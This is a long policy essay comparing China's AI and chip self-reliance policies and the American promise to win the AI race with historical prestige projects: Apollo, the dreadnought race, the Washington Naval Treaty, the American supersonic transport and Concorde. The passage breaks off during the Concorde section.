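American export controls gave China a strategic reason to make its own chips, but they didn't create the ambition. The State Council had listed advanced chips among China's weaknesses in 2017, five years before Biden's controls, and Mao's government had made self-reliance a principle of its science plan in 1956. The controls seem to have made the aim more urgent. Paul Triolo, a DigiChina contributor, notes that the previous five-year plan treated chips as part of ordinary industrial modernisation, whereas the new one calls for "decisive breakthroughs".

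China has also put self-reliance ahead of faster AI progress. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to favour its own chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). Chinese AI companies therefore had less computing power than they could have bought. Accepting slower progress now makes sense if Washington may cut off the supply again, though a government that wanted the best possible models immediately would have let companies buy more.

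The policy also benefits domestic companies. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management told DigiChina that the finance ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for Chinese products in government purchasing. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Chipmakers that benefit will probably want to keep this help even if the foreign threat recedes.

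### Competition among local officials

China's central government sets the goals, but local governments do much of the building. According to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether the electricity grid could cope or whether anyone needed the computers. Officials judged by such targets have a reason to build a data centre even if half of it goes unused.

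This competition may have held China back. Training the largest models takes many chips in one place, and ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, written in early 2025, describes Chinese chips as scattered across small clusters, many of them underused. The central government is trying to regain control over where data centres go in its new five-year plan.

Unused data centres are good evidence of a domestic incentive because they meet no strategic need. But they help explain how officials carried out the policy rather than why Beijing chose it.

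### Jobs and stability

Concern for stability gives China's leaders reasons to both promote and restrain AI. In 2017 the State Council expected AI to play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable, partly by detecting changes in the public mood early. It also warned that AI might disrupt employment.

In October 2026 China issued 18 guidelines on AI and jobs. Officials are to assess the risk to jobs before they approve high-impact AI projects, and companies should give affected workers advance notice and help, according to Zhang and Fan (2026) in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*. Chinese courts had already ruled that companies can't dismiss workers simply to replace them with AI.

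It is too early to know how strictly officials will apply the guidelines, but strict enforcement would slow the AI adoption that the government is otherwise promoting. China has accepted such delays before. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to approve its public release. China's leaders seem willing to give up some speed to protect jobs or keep control of information, just as Trump gave up some of America's advantage for trade and good relations.

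### Is China racing?

Sceptics mainly argue that China isn't trying to build AGI before America does. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made it a national target. There was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. When the industry ministry did list AGI as a funding area, it asked for data centres with 1,024 chips, according to ChinaTalk, while American companies were building clusters of about 100,000.

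This view has become harder to defend. In the March 2026 plan, China's leaders promised to "explore" ways of developing AGI. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, but Qian (2026) notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the planners listed it separately from general-purpose models. She describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will soon transform everything. The annual government work report, which sets nearer-term priorities, didn't mention AGI.

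Qian also warns against judging China's progress by how often people there use the term AGI. MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American companies see this kind of automation as a step towards AGI, but a Chinese company may achieve the same result while simply trying to save money.

Chinese spending is large but far below American spending. The credit rating agency Moody's expected China's leading technology companies to invest $140 billion to $165 billion in 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). That is more than double the 2025 figure, but the six largest American cloud companies were on course to spend over $785 billion, about five times as much.

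Public money only partly closes the gap. China set up a 60 billion yuan national AI fund in 2025 and was reportedly considering a network of data centres that would cost about 2 trillion yuan over five years, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026). That would be roughly $60 billion a year. Even if all of it were added to the Chinese companies' own investment, the American companies would still spend more than three times that total.

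Chinese companies have less money and can't freely buy the best chips, so their low spending doesn't prove low ambition. Despite these limits, their models were only about seven months behind the leading American ones in August 2026, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026).

China's pursuit of military AI is better evidence of rivalry. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of procurement requests that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024, and found that the military was seeking AI for every domain of warfare. The requests show what officers wanted rather than what they received, and any modern army would want much of it. Still, an American president has to plan for Chinese weapons that use AI, whatever China's leaders think about AGI.

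A study described in Inkstick's *Why the US and China are Leading the AI Race* concludes that government spending and military integration were decisive in making both countries leaders in AI. But the study compared only these two countries, and it would also need to examine countries that fell behind to show that these factors were decisive.

China is competing with the United States for industrial and military strength, but it isn't yet staking its economy on reaching AGI first. Brookings describes it as racing instead to make AI cheaper, spread it more widely and put it into robots and cars. This leaves the strategic case for American military research intact, but it greatly weakens the claim that America must abandon safety rules because China is racing to build AGI.

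### Russia, the Emirates and Britain

Countries with little chance of overtaking America or China also promise to lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that in April 2025 the European Commission declared that it wanted the European Union to become "a global leader" in AI. Governments can make such promises without committing any money, so it helps to check whether they then spent any.

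Russia mostly did not commit to winning the AI race. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". This was a prediction rather than a promise, and it became famous because of what it suggested about the stakes, not because Russia was close to winning. Two years later Putin approved a national AI strategy, and his government then planned to spend roughly 30 billion roubles, or about $400 million, on its main AI programme from 2021 to 2024. By comparison, according to ChinaTalk, Alibaba alone promised in 2025 to invest $52.4 billion in computing over three years, more than a hundred times as much per year.

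The United Arab Emirates has spent heavily on AI. In 2017 it appointed the world's first minister for AI and set out to become a world leader in the field by 2031. Its state-backed funds have since invested in American AI companies, and in 2025 it announced a huge data centre complex in Abu Dhabi. AI suits the country's rulers because it offers prestige and income that doesn't depend on oil. But the complex needs American chips, so the US government can delay it.

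In August 2024, weeks after winning an election, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to make Britain a world leader in AI, and that June his government revived the supercomputer project with up to £750 million in funding.

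### Is it easier to change course without elections?

China's leaders can change policy without worrying that an opponent will use the change against them in an election. They also control the press and official statistics, so they can redefine a target instead of admitting they missed it. Xi has made larger reversals than slowing down AI would require. His government dropped most of the strict zero-Covid policy he had personally championed within weeks of street protests in late 2022, and he stayed in power. His government also cracked down on technology companies and later courted them again.

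Like elections, economic interests can make it hard for a government to change course. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace told DigiChina that even without democracy it is "politically hard to lay off miners" and cut off coal companies that pay taxes. AI is creating similar interests, including subsidised chipmakers and local governments that have invested in data centres, and their number will grow as the spending continues.

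Elections can make a reversal easier, because a new government can blame the old one. Labour had no reason to defend the Conservatives' plan for a supercomputer, and Trump had no reason to defend Biden's order on AI safety. Xi has led China since before the 2017 plan, so he would have to abandon his own policy to reverse it.

The lack of elections therefore probably makes it easier for China to change how it talks about AI and how fast it moves, but not necessarily to stop the spending. The wording of its promises may matter just as much. China can meet its targets for using AI even if America stays ahead, and Xi could slow down without publicly conceding a race. The main exception is the goal of becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, but that is vague enough for Beijing to declare success. Trump's promise is also vague, but he promised to win, so his opponents can call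 any slowdown a defeat.

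## Why did Kennedy promise the Moon, and could he have withdrawn?

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, mainly to restore American prestige after a Soviet triumph in space and a failed invasion of Cuba. He wasn't very interested in space, and most Americans came to think the project cost too much. Ten days after announcing it, he suggested to the Soviet leader that their countries go to the Moon together. NASA's Project Apollo is a useful precedent for the promise to win the AI race because historians can read what officials wrote when they chose the goal and can hear recordings of Kennedy discussing it in private.

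### The missile gap

During the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy said that the Soviet Union was overtaking America in long-range nuclear missiles. This "missile gap" didn't exist. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, fewer than America had. Kennedy may have believed the claim when he made it, since earlier official estimates had been much higher. But the claim was also politically useful, because his opponent, Richard Nixon, was vice president in the government Kennedy was blaming. Kennedy and his advisers thought Nixon was vulnerable on space for the same reason, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. The Soviets had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, while Nixon was in office.

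Kennedy's false claim that America was behind in missiles did him little harm. By autumn 1961 his own officials were saying openly that America was ahead, but he kept building more missiles. He had warned of a danger without promising a result, so nobody could hold him to one.

Kennedy held back from a Moon program when he took office, so campaign politics alone was not enough to make him commit to one.

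### A goal that two presidents declined

NASA's engineers chose the Moon before any president did. At a planning meeting in May 1959, George Low, who ran human spaceflight at the agency's headquarters, recommended a landing as the long-range goal, with intermediate steps, because this approach would be "easier to sell", according to NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959). President Eisenhower was not persuaded. His advisers estimated that a landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of $8 billion for Apollo's earlier flights. When someone reminded him that Queen Isabella had paid for Columbus's voyages, he replied that he was "not about to hock his jewels", according to the historian Logsdon's *Project Apollo*.

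Kennedy's advisers were sceptical too. In December 1960 one of them asked whether America should leave the race for space "firsts" and spend the money on something more useful. In March 1961 NASA asked Kennedy for money to build the Apollo spacecraft. He put off the decision, though he approved $114 million for more powerful rockets. His science adviser was looking for space projects that America and the Soviet Union could share.

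Kennedy knew in March that the Soviets had more powerful rockets. If that had been a sufficient strategic reason to go to the Moon, he could have funded the spacecraft then. Over the next two months, the Soviet lead barely changed, but people around the world became aware of it.

### Looking for a race to win

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said, "Let the capitalist countries catch up with our country!" Congress and the American public demanded a response. Two days after the flight, Kennedy told his advisers, "If someone can just tell me how to catch up", and added that nothing was more important. But he had let a friendly magazine reporter sit in on the meeting, so he may have wanted to look determined.

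On 17 April Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. They failed within days, after Kennedy decided not to send American forces to help. Logsdon thinks the failure increased Kennedy's need for a success, while NASA considers its influence less clear than that of Gagarin's flight. On 20 April, just after the invasion collapsed, Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson for a list of options. The timing makes the request look like an attempt to distract from the defeat, but Kennedy also signed a law that day putting Johnson in charge of the council that advised on space.

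Kennedy's memo to Johnson shows that he was choosing a space project by whether America could win with it. He asked whether America could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing, and whether any other project promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked about cost and working hours, but not which project would be most useful to scientists or the armed forces.

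NASA answered two days later that the Soviets would certainly be first with a laboratory, but that America might land a man on the Moon in 1967. A 1967 landing would raise the agency's ten-year costs from $22.3 billion to $33.7 billion. Officials also pointed out that America already led in communications and weather satellites, which would help people all over the world, though they conceded that communications satellites were "not as dramatic" as human flight.

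Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket designer, explained that the Moon was a good choice because the Soviet lead would matter much less. A landing required a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one, so both countries would have to build a new rocket. He gave America a "sporting chance" of being first to fly a crew around the Moon and an "excellent chance" of being first to land one.

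### Prestige, security and votes

James Webb, the head of NASA, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, made the formal case on 8 May in a memo that their staffs had put together over a weekend. They wrote that a country might have four reasons for a space project: science, commercial or civilian value, military value and prestige. America was already ahead scientifically and militarily, and was not behind in commercial or civilian value. It was behind in spectacular achievements, so they recommended going to the Moon for prestige. They expected such projects to affect military strength "only indirectly if at all".

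Security played some part. Webb and McNamara thought that the large Soviet rockets might one day matter militarily. They also called exploration of the Moon "part of the battle along the fluid front of the cold war". In their view, other countries would judge the American and Soviet systems partly by what each achieved in space, so prestige was itself a strategic asset. The argument is serious, but Eisenhower had faced the same rivalry and refused to pay for a Moon landing, so the rivalry did not compel every president to attempt one.

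None of these officials mentioned elections, but officials rarely put such motives in writing. There are signs of domestic politics around the decision. Overton Brooks, the Louisiana Democrat who chaired the House space committee, pressed Johnson for "unequivocal leadership" in space in a memo of 4 May (Brooks, 1961). Johnson also sounded out other members of Congress to make sure they would support a bold plan.

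Kennedy announced the goal to Congress on 25 May. In the part of the speech about space, reproduced in Universe Today's *I believe this nation should commit itself* (2011), he was open about the contest with the Soviet Union and said it would be better not to go at all than to go halfway. Congress quickly approved another $549 million. Together with the March increase, this raised NASA's budget by 89% over the previous year.

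Local interests affected where the money went. Two days before the speech, Webb told Johnson that Albert Thomas, a Houston congressman who controlled NASA's budget in the House, wanted a large role for the city's Rice University. George Brown, a Houston builder and one of Johnson's main political allies, wanted the same. NASA looked at 23 sites for its new centre for human spaceflight and chose Houston. Politicians from Massachusetts had lobbied Kennedy to put the centre in his home state, but the winters there were too cold for NASA's requirements.

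Domestic politics explains why Kennedy had to respond to Gagarin's flight, and who benefited from the response, better than it explains why he chose the Moon. Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* (2025) reports that a 1961 Gallup poll found 33% in favour of the Moon project and 58% against. Voters wanted Kennedy to do something about the Soviet lead, but most didn't want to pay for a Moon landing.

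### "I'm not that interested in space"

On 21 November 1962 Kennedy met NASA's leaders to discuss whether to ask Congress for more than $400 million in extra funding, which might bring the landing forward by about six months. He secretly taped the discussion, and the transcript became public in 2001.

When Kennedy asked Webb whether Apollo was NASA's top priority, Webb said it was only one of them. Kennedy disagreed, according to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, prepared by Dwayne Day. He said the landing mattered "for political reasons, international political reasons", that losing by six months would be very serious, and that other programmes could wait. If not for the race, he said, the government shouldn't be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space". He complained of "fantastic expenditures which wreck our budget" and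 said the only justification for them was to beat the Soviets after starting behind.

Kennedy made the remark while arguing that Apollo should come before everything else NASA did, though people sometimes quote it as if he wanted to give up on the Moon. He had spoken openly about the rivalry in 1961, but he kept his lack of enthusiasm and his worry about the cost private. Two months before the remark, at Rice University, he had told a crowd that America chose to go to the Moon because it was hard.

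The tape is evidence against the idea that Kennedy was mainly after votes, because he gave a foreign-policy reason in private. He knew the recorder was running, so the evidence is imperfect, but he also said things that would have embarrassed him if they had leaked.

Webb worried about promising too much. Nobody yet knew whether people could live for long without gravity, and a failure would look worse if Kennedy had called the landing his first priority. Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, didn't want a public commitment to 1967 either. NASA set itself a tight schedule to keep up the pressure, but Kennedy publicly promised a landing only by the end of the decade, so Apollo could run about two years late without him breaking his word.

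Kennedy also kept to his promise even though, in late 1962, there was no solid sign that the Soviets had a programme to land people on the Moon. When a reporter raised this in July 1963, he replied that the point had always been "the capacity to dominate space", which a Moon flight would demonstrate. Eight months earlier, he had told Webb that the point was to get there first. Leaders who can change their reason for racing can therefore continue even if their rival isn't competing.

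### The offer to go together

By September 1963 Kennedy was having doubts. In a recording released by the JFK Library (2011), he asked NASA administrator James Webb why they should spend "that kind of dough" on putting a man on the Moon. He said the project was in "mid-journey", when everyone wonders why they set out, though he thought people might be glad at the end. He also wanted a military use for the spending, because without one "it does look like a stunt".

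On 20 September 1963, Kennedy proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that America and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. He had suggested the same thing to Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, without success, so the proposal was a less sudden change of direction than it looked. NASA concludes that he had been quietly looking for a way out of his commitment almost since he made it.

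That may be too strong, because Kennedy had been interested in cooperation even before Gagarin's flight. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* collects several other explanations. Logsdon links the offer to the policy of easing tensions that Kennedy adopted after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis and that had already produced a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Alton Frye, a RAND Corporation researcher, noted in 1964 that Congress was resisting NASA's budget and that the schedule was slipping. But the historian Giles Alston points out that Kennedy hardly consulted Congress beforehand, which would be odd if he was worried about its support. Arthur Schlesinger, who drafted the speech, remembered adding the idea on a whim and being surprised that Kennedy approved it so quickly.

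Kennedy was apparently serious about a joint flight, since on 12 November he ordered NASA to work out detailed proposals. It would have let him give up the race and still land a man on the Moon. In 1961 he had promised to land "a man" there and bring him back, but he never said that the man had to arrive before a Russian or without one, so a joint flight by 1970 would have met the exact terms of his promise.

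Congress read it differently. Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, wrote to ask whether Kennedy was abandoning the national goal. The White House sent him a copy of a letter in which Kennedy argued that a strong American programme made cooperation possible. Teague told his staff, "I'd just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas." Thomas's subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested to $4.2 billion.

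Kennedy's offer of a joint mission had weakened the best argument for funding Apollo. Members of Congress who supported the program to beat the Soviets had less reason to fund a trip with them, and those who already thought it too expensive could ask why it was still urgent. It also wasn't clear that sharing would save money. Schlesinger expected it to, but Frye thought that combining the two countries' equipment would cost more and delay the landing well into the 1970s.

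In December Congress barred NASA from spending that year's money on a joint landing with any other country without Congress's consent. Johnson, by then president, signed the bill but called the restriction undesirable and unnecessary (Johnson (1963), *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act*). He also said it would have no practical effect, because there was no chance of a joint landing that year.

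The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the speech "very good" and "conciliatory" on the day (Smith, 1963, *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*), but Moscow showed little public interest after that. Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that his father had been fairly receptive, but that the commanders of the Soviet missile forces were firmly opposed. So Kennedy would have needed sceptical groups in both countries to agree.

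Kennedy was murdered on 22 November 1963. Khrushchev had no personal relationship with Johnson, and the idea of a joint Moon landing was abandoned within months. The Space Review argues that the murder turned Apollo into a monument to Kennedy and protected it from cuts until Nixon became president in 1969. Kennedy might have persuaded his supporters to accept a different kind of Moon landing, but Johnson would have had to explain why he was breaking a dead president's promise.

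### An unpopular promise that held

The public never became keen on racing to the Moon. In 1964 only 26% of Americans thought the country should "go all out" to beat the Russians there, and in 1965 only 39% wanted to do everything possible to be first regardless of cost (Gallup, 1999). In October 1965 a majority did favour spending money to send astronauts to the Moon, according to *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003). But Launius found that most people thought Apollo wasn't worth its cost throughout the 1960s, except in July 1969, when Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon and 53% thought it was. The New Atlantis reports that this had fallen to 39% by April 1970, in a Harris poll that mentioned the price.

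Apollo became more popular after it ended. Scientific American cites polls in which the share of people who thought the landing was worth the cost rose from 47% in 1979 to 77% in 1989. The popularity that politicians now associate with Kennedy's promise mostly came too late to benefit the politicians who kept it.

The promise survived partly because politicians did not want to be responsible for breaking it. During a House debate on NASA's funding in the mid-1960s, Claude Pepper of Florida said that if anyone later found fault with the space programme's progress, "I do not want it to be on my hands" (U.S. House of Representatives). A politician in his position had little to gain from a success several years away, but a failure could be traced to his vote. Pepper may also have had a local motive, because the rockets were launched from Florida.

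Congress still cut NASA's request for 1964 by more than 10%, and the following spring Webb would no longer say he was confident of meeting the deadline, only that it was possible if everything went well, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. NASA's budget peaked at about $5.3 billion in 1965 and had fallen below $4 billion by 1969, the year of the landing. It fell partly because developing a rocket costs more than flying it, but the war in Vietnam and new social programmes were also competing for money. The cuts mainly affected what was planned for after Apollo. In 1968, NASA decided to stop making the Saturn V, the only rocket that could take people to the Moon.

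A government can therefore start leaving a race without withdrawing its promise. Johnson and Congress protected the Moon landing, which the public was waiting for, and cut little-known projects planned for later.

### The race the Soviets could deny

Soviet leaders didn't think the Americans were serious about landing on the Moon, and they approved a landing programme of their own only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet rocket designer, had made a landing his top priority that spring. One of his engineers told the historian Asif Siddiqi that an American test flight in May may have prompted this. If so, the United States spent three years racing a rival that hadn't committed to a landing, and American progress then helped to bring about the competition it had feared.

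The Soviets kept their Moon programme secret. Their Moon rocket, the N-1, failed in all four of its test launches between 1969 and 1972. They suspended work on it in 1974 and later cancelled it. Officials maintained that the country had never been racing to the Moon and had preferred robots and space stations, and the government didn't admit otherwise until 1989. Khrushchev and his successors had never given the public a date for a landing, so they had no missed deadline to explain.

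A secret commitment spares a leader embarrassment, but it can still be hard to end because it creates groups with an interest in continuing it. The Soviets kept working on the N-1 for five years after Armstrong's landing, when they could no longer be first. The designers, factories and officials who depended on the project had reasons to continue that had nothing to do with public opinion.

### How a deadline binds and releases

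Kennedy could probably have slowed Apollo. In November 1962 his budget office studied a plan to delay the landing by a year, and NASA's internal target was early enough that the delay would still have met the public deadline. Sharing the project with the Soviet Union would have been harder, because both Congress and Moscow would have had to agree. Cancelling it would have been hardest, because by late 1963 NASA was building or expanding facilities for Apollo in Texas, Florida, Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi, and Kennedy faced an election the next year. He would also have had to admit that he was giving up a goal he had said was not worth pursuing halfway.

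The polls suggest that many voters would have welcomed the savings, but pollsters asked whether Apollo was worth its cost, not how people would feel about a president who had challenged the Soviets and then backed out. Research on what leaders lose by breaking promises deals with that second question.

The deadline made the promise hard to escape, because on 1 January 1970 everyone would know whether Kennedy's goal had been met. It also gave the promise an end point, so after the landing in July 1969 Nixon could cut the programme without breaking the promise. In a Gallup poll taken days after the landing, 53% opposed setting aside money to go to Mars. NASA cancelled three planned Moon landings in 1970, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972.

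Trump's promise to win the AI race has no such end date. A president who wanted to ease off might do well to set a specific, achievable goal, meet it, and declare victory.

### Where AI is different

Apollo depended on public money that Congress had to approve every year, so a president could have ended the project by no longer requesting the money. NASA spent nearly $20 billion on it, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. Private companies, by contrast, pay for most American AI. In 2026 alone, the largest cloud companies were on course to spend far more than Apollo's total cost, even after adjusting for inflation. To slow them, a president would have to restrict what they do with their own money.

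AI also has much more practical use than a Moon landing did. Kennedy's advisers expected the landing to add little to military strength, while AI is already useful in war. The strategic argument for staying ahead is therefore stronger for AI than it was for Apollo, and a president who slowed down would be taking a more serious risk than Kennedy would have.

Communities have also been less welcoming to AI than they were to Apollo. In 1961 governors and business leaders across the country lobbied NASA to build its new centre near them, whereas in 2026 voters approved nearly every ballot measure to restrict data centres. Apollo was unpopular with taxpayers but welcome in the places that hosted it, which gave it determined defenders in Congress. AI has fewer defenders of that kind and relies more on companies and investors.

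Those companies have more reason to continue than Apollo's contractors did. In 1962 Boeing offered to put 7,000 people to work on the Saturn rocket when NASA wanted only 3,900, and McDonnell hoped to sell its two-man spacecraft to the Air Force as well. But the government was almost their only customer, and when it stopped buying Moon rockets, they stopped making them. AI companies have more than a billion users, and would still compete for them with each other and with China if Trump dropped his promise.

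## Which other prestige projects were stopped, and how?

Governments have abandoned several expensive projects that they began partly for prestige, and the politicians who ended them seem to have suffered little political damage. But usually a legislature or a new leader ended the project, rather than the leader who had promised it. New leaders sometimes failed too. In 1964, a new British government tried to leave the Concorde airliner project, but a treaty with France made it hard to withdraw.

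### Eight battleships instead of four

Britain's Liberals won the 1906 election under the slogan "Peace, Retrenchment, and Reform", as Matthew Johnson recalls in *Peace and Retrenchment?* Three years later they planned to start four battleships but built eight.

The ships were dreadnoughts, a new type that made older battleships obsolete. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, believed Germany was secretly speeding up construction of its own dreadnoughts. Reginald McKenna, the Admiralty's minister, warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 by the spring of 1912. The Conservative opposition demanded eight British ships at once, and one of its MPs, George Wyndham, coined the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait".

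Two ministers, David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, thought four ships were enough. Churchill later joked that the Admiralty had demanded six, the ministers who wanted to save money had offered four, "and we finally compromised on eight", according to the International Churchill Society (2017). The government agreed to order four immediately and four more if fears about Germany proved justified. That July it ordered the second four, citing Austrian and Italian plans to build battleships.

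H. H. Mulliner, who ran an ordnance company, helped start the scare. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* describes how he told ministers that Germany was rapidly producing naval guns. Ten days later the government published its plan for the eight ships. But the cabinet had already been arguing for months, so his warning was probably not decisive.

Germany had nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, about half of what McKenna had feared. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, explains that the political scientist Charles Glaser uses the term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that is poorly matched to a country's actual security situation. The term only partly fits Britain's build-up, because Britain imported much of its food and had a small army, so it had a strategic need for a lead at sea. Domestic pressure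 better explains why it bought so large a lead so quickly.

The German fleet also had supporters at home. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz persuaded parliament to pass laws in 1898 and 1900 that set the fleet's size and a schedule for replacing ships, which made it hard for later parliaments to refuse the money. Steelmakers and shipyards profited, and the Navy League, a patriotic society backed by the steelmaker Krupp, campaigned for more ships. In 1930 the historian Eckart Kehr argued that the fleet was part of a bargain in which industrialists got ships and landowners got grain tariffs. Many later historians have given more weight to the rivalry with Britain.

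In Germany, warships were more popular than the taxes needed to pay for them. In 1909 the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, resigned after parliament rejected his inheritance tax, which was meant partly to pay for the fleet. From 1912 the government gave the army priority and slowed the building of large warships, but it never announced that it had given up the naval race.

By then Churchill was running the British navy and had come to support a big fleet, but in March 1912 he proposed a one-year "naval holiday". If Germany didn't start the three large ships it planned for 1913, Britain would cancel five of its own. Kaiser Wilhelm II replied that only allies could make such an arrangement, and Churchill tried again in 1913 without success. A pause would have preserved Britain's lead, so Germany had little reason to accept. But the offer was politically safe for Churchill, because if Germany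 refused, he could blame it when speaking to Liberals who disliked the expense.

### How the navies stopped together

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned expensive new battleships. Congress had voted in 1916 for a fleet to match any in the world, but American taxpayers were now tired of paying for armaments, and churches and women's groups campaigned for disarmament. In May 1921 the Senate voted 74–0 for a proposal by William Borah, a Republican, to negotiate naval cuts with Britain and Japan. Japan was spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy.

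At a conference in Washington that November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 large American warships, some of them unfinished, if the other naval powers made similar cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. For every five tons that America and Britain could each have, Japan could have three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The five countries also agreed to stop building such ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

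Britain had to accept equality with America after more than a century as the leading naval power. Lloyd George, now prime minister, could defend this more easily than a cut by Britain alone, because the Americans were scrapping ships too. Hughes gave up ships that Congress might never have paid to finish. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to one.

Japanese politicians took a much greater risk. The naval limit was popular with taxpayers in 1922, but many naval officers resented their country's lower limit, which could look like a national humiliation. In 1930, after Japan had signed a second naval treaty, a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds the next year. In 1934 Japan announced that it would withdraw from the Washington treaty.

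It also helped that battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so each country could check what the others were doing. AI would be harder to check. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake advances in AI and so lead its rivals to chase something that may not be achievable.

### Kennedy's supersonic airliner

In June 1963 Pan American, then the leading American international airline, reserved six Concordes, the supersonic airliners that Britain and France were developing. The next day President Kennedy called for the United States to develop its own, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*.

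The aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the Air Force had pressed for the supersonic transport because they feared that foreign dominance of the market would damage American prestige and exports. But *The Supersonic Transport*, a 1974 account by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, reports that the institute whose market estimates Kennedy used had found "no economic justification" for the aircraft. Primack and von Hippel clearly sympathise with the scientists who opposed it, though they support their account with official reports and testimony.

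Kennedy told Congress that stopping the supersonic aircraft project might be justified if engineers could not solve the technical problems, if the aircraft was not economical, or if people would not tolerate its sonic boom. A sonic boom is the bang heard all along the path of an aircraft flying faster than sound.

Boeing abandoned its first design for a supersonic airliner because the machinery for moving the wings was too heavy. The plane's planned weight more than doubled, from 350,000 pounds to 750,000, which made its sonic boom stronger. In 1964 the government subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. Afterwards, only 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, which were weaker than those Boeing's final design would make. In 1966 an official told The New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom".

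Richard Nixon ordered two reviews of the American supersonic airliner project when he became president in 1969. Both were unfavourable, and a group of outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the contracts. One panel doubted that Concorde, the original reason for the project, would succeed. Nixon continued anyway because he wanted America "to continue to lead the world in air transport", and his administration tried to keep the reports confidential. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told one member of Congress "I am a soldier" when defending the project, although he had advised against it in private.

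Kennedy's conditions did little to stop the project because each president decided for himself whether to apply them. Congress had to stop it by refusing the money, which was difficult at first because the two senators from Washington State, where Boeing was based, sat on powerful committees and could do favours for colleagues or punish them. After one of them, Warren Magnuson, won a vote in 1967, he boasted that he could have won over half of his nineteen opponents if he had needed to.

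This changed once the public started paying attention. An aide to Magnuson later explained that trading votes works "when the issue is not that big". William Shurcliff, who helped run a physics laboratory, founded a league against the sonic boom and spent his evenings and weekends sending newspapers maps of the areas it would affect. Fifteen economists, from the conservative Milton Friedman to the liberal John Kenneth Galbraith, criticised the project. Garwin testified that one of the aircraft would make as much noise at take-off as 50 jumbo jets. When the government sent members of Congress a map of the contracts their states could expect, the economist George Eads drew another showing that nearly every state would pay more in taxes than it got back.

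The House approved money for the supersonic transport (SST) by only 176 votes to 172 in May 1970, and the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41 that December. The House later voted no as well, and Time's *How the SST Died* reports that the Senate voted it down again in March 1971, 51 to 46. Nixon tried to revive the project that May but lost by 58 to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). The government had spent nearly $1 billion on the project, and HistoryLink attributes 7,500 layoffs to its cancellation.

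Time called the March vote, in which 17 Republican senators voted against Nixon, a sharp rebuke to him. But he won 49 of the 50 states the following year, so the defeat evidently didn't ruin him politically. Supporters of the aircraft could blame Congress for stopping it. It is less clear what would have happened if Nixon had cancelled it himself, because he had publicly linked it to American greatness and, in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, had urged senators to maintain the country's "technological leadership".

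### Concorde and the missing exit

Britain's government had doubts about Concorde from the beginning. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) reproduces a 1998 seminar at which former ministers and officials described what happened. When the cabinet discussed the project in 1962, the deputy prime minister, Rab Butler, predicted that his colleagues would approve it and regret it. According to Peter Baldwin, an official who worked for the cabinet, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan settled the matter by saying he would not let the French president, Charles de Gaulle, build it alone. The estimated cost was £150 million to £170 million.

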